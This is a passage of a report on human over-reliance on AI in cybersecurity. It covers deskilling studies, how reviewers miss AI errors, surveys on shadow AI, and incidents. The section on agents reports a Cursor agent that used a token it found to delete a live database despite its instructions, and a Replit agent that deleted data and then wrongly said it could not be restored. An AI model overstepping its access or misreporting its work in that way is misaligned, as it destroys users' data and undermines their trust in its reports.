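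However, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues weakens this explanation. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 examinations over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving in the examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either, and three years of practice may again have masked a loss of skill.

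For software, the best evidence concerns skills that people never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research.

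The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find out why code fails. A likely reason is that programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Programmers also need this skill to review code written by AI, so the result is relevant to over-reliance as well as dependence.

Scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write all the code scored 39% on average, while seven who asked only conceptual questions scored 65% and took less than three minutes longer. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect the people rather than the method.

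In *How does AI impact skill formation?* (2026), the software engineer Goedecke objects to treating the experiment as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The objection is fair, because the researchers tested one unfamiliar library on one day and told participants to work as fast as possible. They did not test whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Even if no one forgets anything, a company could still reach ANSSI's outcome if its experts retire and their successors have learned the job with AI.

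Studies outside the workplace also suggest that help from AI may not build skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores by 48% on practice problems but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged content more accurately with a chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy after these conversations declined over four weeks. Fatigue may explain part of that decline.

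### What review catches: a worked example

ANSSI and the other agencies rely on human validation more than on any other official remedy. These results matter for it because the number of faults that get through is the number of outputs, multiplied by the share that are faulty, multiplied by the share of faults that reviewers miss.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 firewall rules and a person reviews each one. All the numbers here are invented.

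| Faulty rules | Reviewers catch | Faults caught | Faults that reach the firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 20 (2%) | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 (1%) | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 10 (1%) | 50% | 5 | 5 |

An organisation that starts in the top row might replace its AI system with one that makes half as many errors. If the reviewers stay as attentive as before, the number of errors that reach the firewall falls from four to two. But if they come to trust the new system and catch only half of its errors, the number rises to five, which leaves the firewall slightly less secure than before. To keep the number at four or below, reviewers would have to catch at least 60% of the errors.

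A higher volume of rules can have the same effect. If the better system is so convenient that the team produces 3,000 rules, 30 will be faulty, and six will get through even if reviewers still catch 80%, which may be harder with three times as much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives a hint of this pressure at one company, where the share of developers' activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11% after they adopted AI.

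There is evidence that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports on people who checked matches from face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers were worse at catching those that remained. Inattention was not necessarily the reason, since the faces that good software still confuses may also look more alike to people. If an organisation's reviewers caught 80% of errors last year, it cannot assume that they will still do so after an upgrade.

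Skill may decline along with attention. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a theoretical study, argues that better automated checking lowers the return on human checking skill because fewer errors are left to find. Employers may then reasonably spend their training money elsewhere, which leaves reviewers less prepared for the errors that do occur.

Human validation depends on reviewers staying alert, and over-reliance on the AI system makes them less alert. A second reviewer helps only if that person does not trust the first reviewer the way the first trusts the AI system.

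The problem is limited if the system is accurate enough. If fewer than 0.4% of the rules were faulty, fewer than four faults would reach the firewall even with no review. The danger is greatest when a system is accurate enough to win people's trust but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. The number of faults also doesn't measure their severity, since an attacker may need only one open server.

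### Designing review to keep people attentive

The best reply to this argument is that attention depends on how an organisation sets up the work. A person who clicks "approve" 200 times a day will probably stop reading, but a different procedure could make it harder to approve without reading.

The best-supported method is cognitive forcing, which requires people to think about a decision before they can accept the AI's suggestion. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the risks of having AI write software from plain-language instructions, reports that such measures have reduced over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions. In ANSSI's firewall example, an administrator might have to list the addresses that need access before seeing the proposed rule. A rule that admits the whole internet would then contradict that list.

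This evidence does not show how long the effect lasts. People may learn to fill in the box without thinking, as they learned to click past disclaimers. Reviewers might also reject more good outputs, so an organisation would need to measure wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals.

Another option is to plant known errors among the real outputs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this as a way to measure how many flaws get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. If an organisation planted 50 faulty firewall rules, blocked them from taking effect, and found that reviewers caught 25, it would know that its reviewers were catching errors at the 50% rate in the table. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may also read more carefully, though the proposal doesn't establish this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that planted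 errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

To preserve the skill itself, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI system switched off, and separate audits of how staff perform with and without it. This would give staff the practice that ANSSI's degraded mode lacks. The colonoscopy studies offer only mixed support for the recommendation, because doctors in both Poland and Japan continued to do some examinations without AI, and only the Polish group appeared to get worse.

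*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI use in cyber investigations. It notes that even a carefully designed system of checkpoints had not been tested to see whether analysts caught errors at them. Meta's engineers found that good review also takes time, and an employer who adopted AI to save time will be tempted to cut that review.

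## What surveys and reported incidents show

Surveys give some idea of how many organisations lack training or rules for AI, and of how often employees use unapproved tools. Experiments can show that people miss AI errors, but they don't measure either of these.

### How many organisations have rules for AI

The most careful British source is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities in late 2025 and asked about AI in detail for the first time. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) and the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) also estimate how many businesses use AI.

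Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed individuals instead for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne researchers worked with KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Their sample of 48,000 people in 47 countries included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* summarises their results on training and policies.

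IBM (2026) publishes a yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach. The Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed account of the latest edition, points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI | Rules for AI |
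|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Home Office | UK businesses of all sizes | 21% | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI manage its security risks |
| UK government, business data survey | UK businesses that handle digitised data | 41% | 17% of those using AI have no policy |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | About 35% | No figure |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Individuals in 47 countries | 58% of employees | 40% say their workplace has a policy or guidance on generative AI |
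| IBM | 602 breached organisations in 16 countries | No figure | 32% have a finished AI governance policy |

Estimates of AI use differ partly because some surveys count businesses and others count people. A town might have nine shops with five employees each and one factory with 455. If everyone at the factory uses AI and nobody at the shops does, 10% of the town's businesses use AI, but 91% of its workers do. Most British businesses are tiny, which lowers any figure that gives each business equal weight. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. DSIT and the Home Office found that 45% of large businesses had "adopted some AI tools", while the business data survey found that 82% used AI for at least one purpose.

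The two British figures on rules are not directly comparable. The first implies that about three-quarters of businesses do nothing about AI's security risks, but about a third of the businesses it covers had not yet adopted AI. The second puts the share of AI users without a policy at only 17%, but it may count informal policies, because even among large businesses only 56% had a formal written one. A firm that tells its staff to use AI sensibly might count as having a policy without having any way to manage the risks.

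IBM's figures worsened from the previous year. According to ComplexDiscovery, the share of breached organisations with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%, the share that trained employees on AI risks from 36% to 30%, and the share that regularly audited for unapproved AI from 34% to 29%. The researchers recruit different organisations each year, so the declines do not mean that any particular company dropped its controls. The sample is not random, and Ponemon considers it biased towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

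These surveys support ANSSI's starting point, that many people lack training. Only 39% of people in the Melbourne study reported any AI training. In Britain, 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year, compared with 84% of large ones. The surveys don't show whether training would have prevented over-reliance, and the experiments give only modest grounds for thinking it would.

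### How common shadow AI is

None of these surveys directly measures shadow AI as ANSSI defines it. DSIT and the Home Office interviewed the person most responsible for cybersecurity at each business, who cannot report tools that employees have not disclosed. Some of the 45% of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them may have staff who use it every day.

Employees know which AI tools they use but may not admit it. Almost half of those in the Melbourne study still admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive information to public tools, according to TechInformed. Such breaches overlap with shadow AI but also include entering forbidden data into an approved chatbot. They exclude using a public chatbot at a company with no rules. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, just before ANSSI published its analysis.

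In IBM's more recent figures, security incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of the breached organisations, up from 20% a year earlier. The sample excludes organisations that used unapproved tools without suffering a breach, so these figures do not measure the share of all organisations with shadow AI or the chance that shadow AI will lead to a breach.

ANSSI associates shadow AI with data loss, regulatory violations and damage to reputation. ComplexDiscovery reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents in the study led to data loss or compromise, 35% damaged the organisation's reputation and about a fifth led to a regulatory fine. It also reports that 42% disrupted operations, which ANSSI does not mention in connection with shadow AI.

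### Whether shadow AI makes breaches more expensive

In IBM's study, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), compares the $5.39 million with $4.63 million, which is the cost of shadow AI breaches in the previous year's edition, not the cost of breaches without shadow AI.

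The average for all breaches includes those with shadow AI, so comparing shadow AI breaches with that average understates how much more they cost than the rest. If 43% of breaches involved shadow AI and cost $5.39 million on average, and the overall average was $4.99 million, the other 57% must have cost about $4.69 million on average, or about $700,000 less.

Something other than shadow AI may have caused the extra cost. A multinational with 50,000 employees is more likely than a small firm to have someone using an unapproved chatbot, and it also has more customer records to lose, so its breach would cost more even if the chatbot played no part. A company that does not know which AI tools its staff use may also not know where its data is, which would slow its response to any attack. The study examines each factor separately and does not adjust for the others. It also extrapolates costs instead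 of taking them from financial records.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) stated that shadow AI and lack of governance "are driving up breach costs", but a fairer reading is that they occur alongside higher costs.

An ordinary business is also unlikely to face a bill of this size. In the survey by DSIT and the Home Office, the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the top 5% of costs started at £4,000. That survey counts failed attempts, such as a phishing email that nobody opened, and most of the businesses in it are very small. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* criticises other surveys for omitting organisations with fewer than 50 employees, which are the overwhelming majority.

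### Confidential data in chatbots

The clearest case of shadow AI comes from Australia, where the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority runs a programme that buys, rebuilds or raises homes in areas at risk of flooding. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' personal information to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

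The authority had not authorised the tool, a spokesperson said in Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals*. It disclosed the breach more than six months after the upload. It first thought up to 3,000 people might be affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*, but later put the number at 2,031. It had found no evidence that a third party had obtained the data.

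This is almost exactly the leak ANSSI describes. It was expensive even though no attacker was involved, because the authority had to review every row, bring in forensic analysts and contact the people affected. There is no sign that the contractor accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT or that the authority depended on the tool, so the case does not support the rest of the scenario.

In a similar case, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US agency CISA, uploaded sensitive files to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, Politico reported in January 2026. The files were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only", according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. CISA blocked ChatGPT by default, but its IT office had given Gottumukkala a temporary exception.

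The use was therefore authorised and was not shadow AI, at least on CISA's account. The agency says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, but MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short-term exception* notes that Politico reported security warnings as late as the first week of August. If Politico is right, it is less clear that the exception covered every upload. Either way, the case shows a weakness in governance, because CISA had decided who could use the tool but had not kept sensitive files out of it. The security warnings did at least reveal the uploads, which senior officials then reviewed.

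In its February 2026 threat report, ANSSI gives an older example of an accidental leak, which it dates to June 2023. Samsung employees disclosed sensitive information about semiconductor technology through their ChatGPT accounts. ANSSI does not say whether Samsung had approved the tool, so its account does not establish that this was shadow AI.

According to the same report, between 2022 and 2023 criminals used infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords, to compromise more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they resold on forums. Buyers may be able to read an account's past conversations. ANSSI does not estimate how many of the accounts contained work material. The threat is more serious with shadow AI because an employer cannot require a second login step on a personal account or close it when the employee leaves.

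### AI agents with too much access

AI agents can do damage without leaking anything. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software manages reservations for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and Gizmochina describes the sequence:

1. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with account credentials.
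2. Instead of asking for help, it searched the company's code and found an access token in a separate file.
3. It used the token to delete a storage volume, which held the live database.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

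PocketOS seems to have relied on those instructions as a safeguard, which is over-reliance in a broad sense. But this differs from the case of a reviewer who approves a bad firewall rule after a glance, because nobody had a chance to review the deletion. Requiring human approval for irreversible actions, as the Australian-led guidance on agents recommends, would have created that chance. The incident was not shadow AI, since the founder was using the tool himself. It does not show dependence on AI either, because PocketOS and its customers lost their records, not an AI system they could no longer do without.

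A case from July 2025 is closer to ANSSI's concern about people who cannot tell when AI is wrong. An agent from the software company Replit deleted live data belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that he could not restore the earlier version. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway. A user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

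*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells tools for controlling agents, so it has an interest in reporting many cases.

### What incident reports leave out

Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm while those 188 cases occurred. The failure rate would be nearly 2% if the cases came from 10,000 tasks, but about 0.02% if they came from a million. An organisation deciding whether to use agents needs to know that rate, which can't be calculated from a collection of incidents alone.

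Many incidents also stay private. In the survey by DSIT and the Home Office, only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. The New South Wales authority published its breach in an official register, and the PocketOS incident became widely known because the company's founder wrote about it online. But a private company can restore its database without the incident appearing in any public record, and an employer may never learn what staff paste into a chatbot on their own phones. The British survey has no category for such leaks. The nearest is unauthorised access to files or networks by staff, which 1% of businesses reported.

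Accounts of even a well-known incident can differ on its cause. The OECD summary attributes the PocketOS deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. Balinov (2026), in *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, blames a token with too many permissions, backups that were lost along with the original data, and the lack of a check on destructive actions. Both explanations can be true, but only the second describes an organisational failure of the kind in ANSSI's scenario.

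A lack of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. ANSSI knew of no case in which someone had corrupted the training data of a generative AI system, although this kind of attack is one of the five main scenarios in its 2025 analysis. The public record therefore supports the human scenario more than the attack on training data. But attackers who corrupt training data try to go unnoticed, so some cases may remain undiscovered. Technological dependence is hard to detect too, because staff who have lost the ability to work without AI may not find out until it fails, and news reports may then describe only an outage.

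### Banning unapproved tools or supplying approved ones

Security specialists disagree about how to control shadow AI. The French journalist Boero (2026) asked six of them in *Shadow AI : faut-il interdire l'IA fantôme en entreprise ?*, and not all favoured a ban.

A ban is simple, and software can enforce part of it. If the New South Wales authority had blocked ChatGPT on its network and computers, the contractor could not have uploaded the spreadsheet from there. A ban may also be the only acceptable rule for some material. The main objection is that people who find AI useful will use it on their phones, where the employer cannot see it. An approved tool gives them less reason to do so, and the employer can negotiate how the provider stores and uses the data. One charity told researchers for DSIT and the Home Office that it had become more open to AI but had given its team a closed tool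 to keep data inside the organisation.

There is some evidence that supplying approved AI tools draws people away from unapproved ones. *69 % des salariés français utilisent l'IA* reports that the security company Netskope found French organisations had steadily reduced the risks of shadow AI by encouraging staff to switch from personal AI accounts to tools the organisation manages. The share of people using AI rose from 43% to 69% over the same year, so the risks did not fall because people used AI less. However, Netskope sells software that monitors and controls AI use, and moving staff to managed accounts does not necessarily reduce leaks. The CISA case shows that sensitive files can end up in a tool the employer has allowed.

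A better test would compare similar offices within one organisation. Some would block public chatbots, some would provide an approved tool, and some would do both. The employer would then count how often sensitive data left each office. The count would need to include private devices as far as possible, perhaps through anonymous questionnaires, or blocking would look more effective than it was.

Either policy requires an organisation to know which AI tools its staff already use. ComplexDiscovery suggests monitoring the network, which CISA also recommends, and checking login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. These checks can also show which tasks staff want AI for, and so which tasks an approved tool would have to do well enough to replace the public one.
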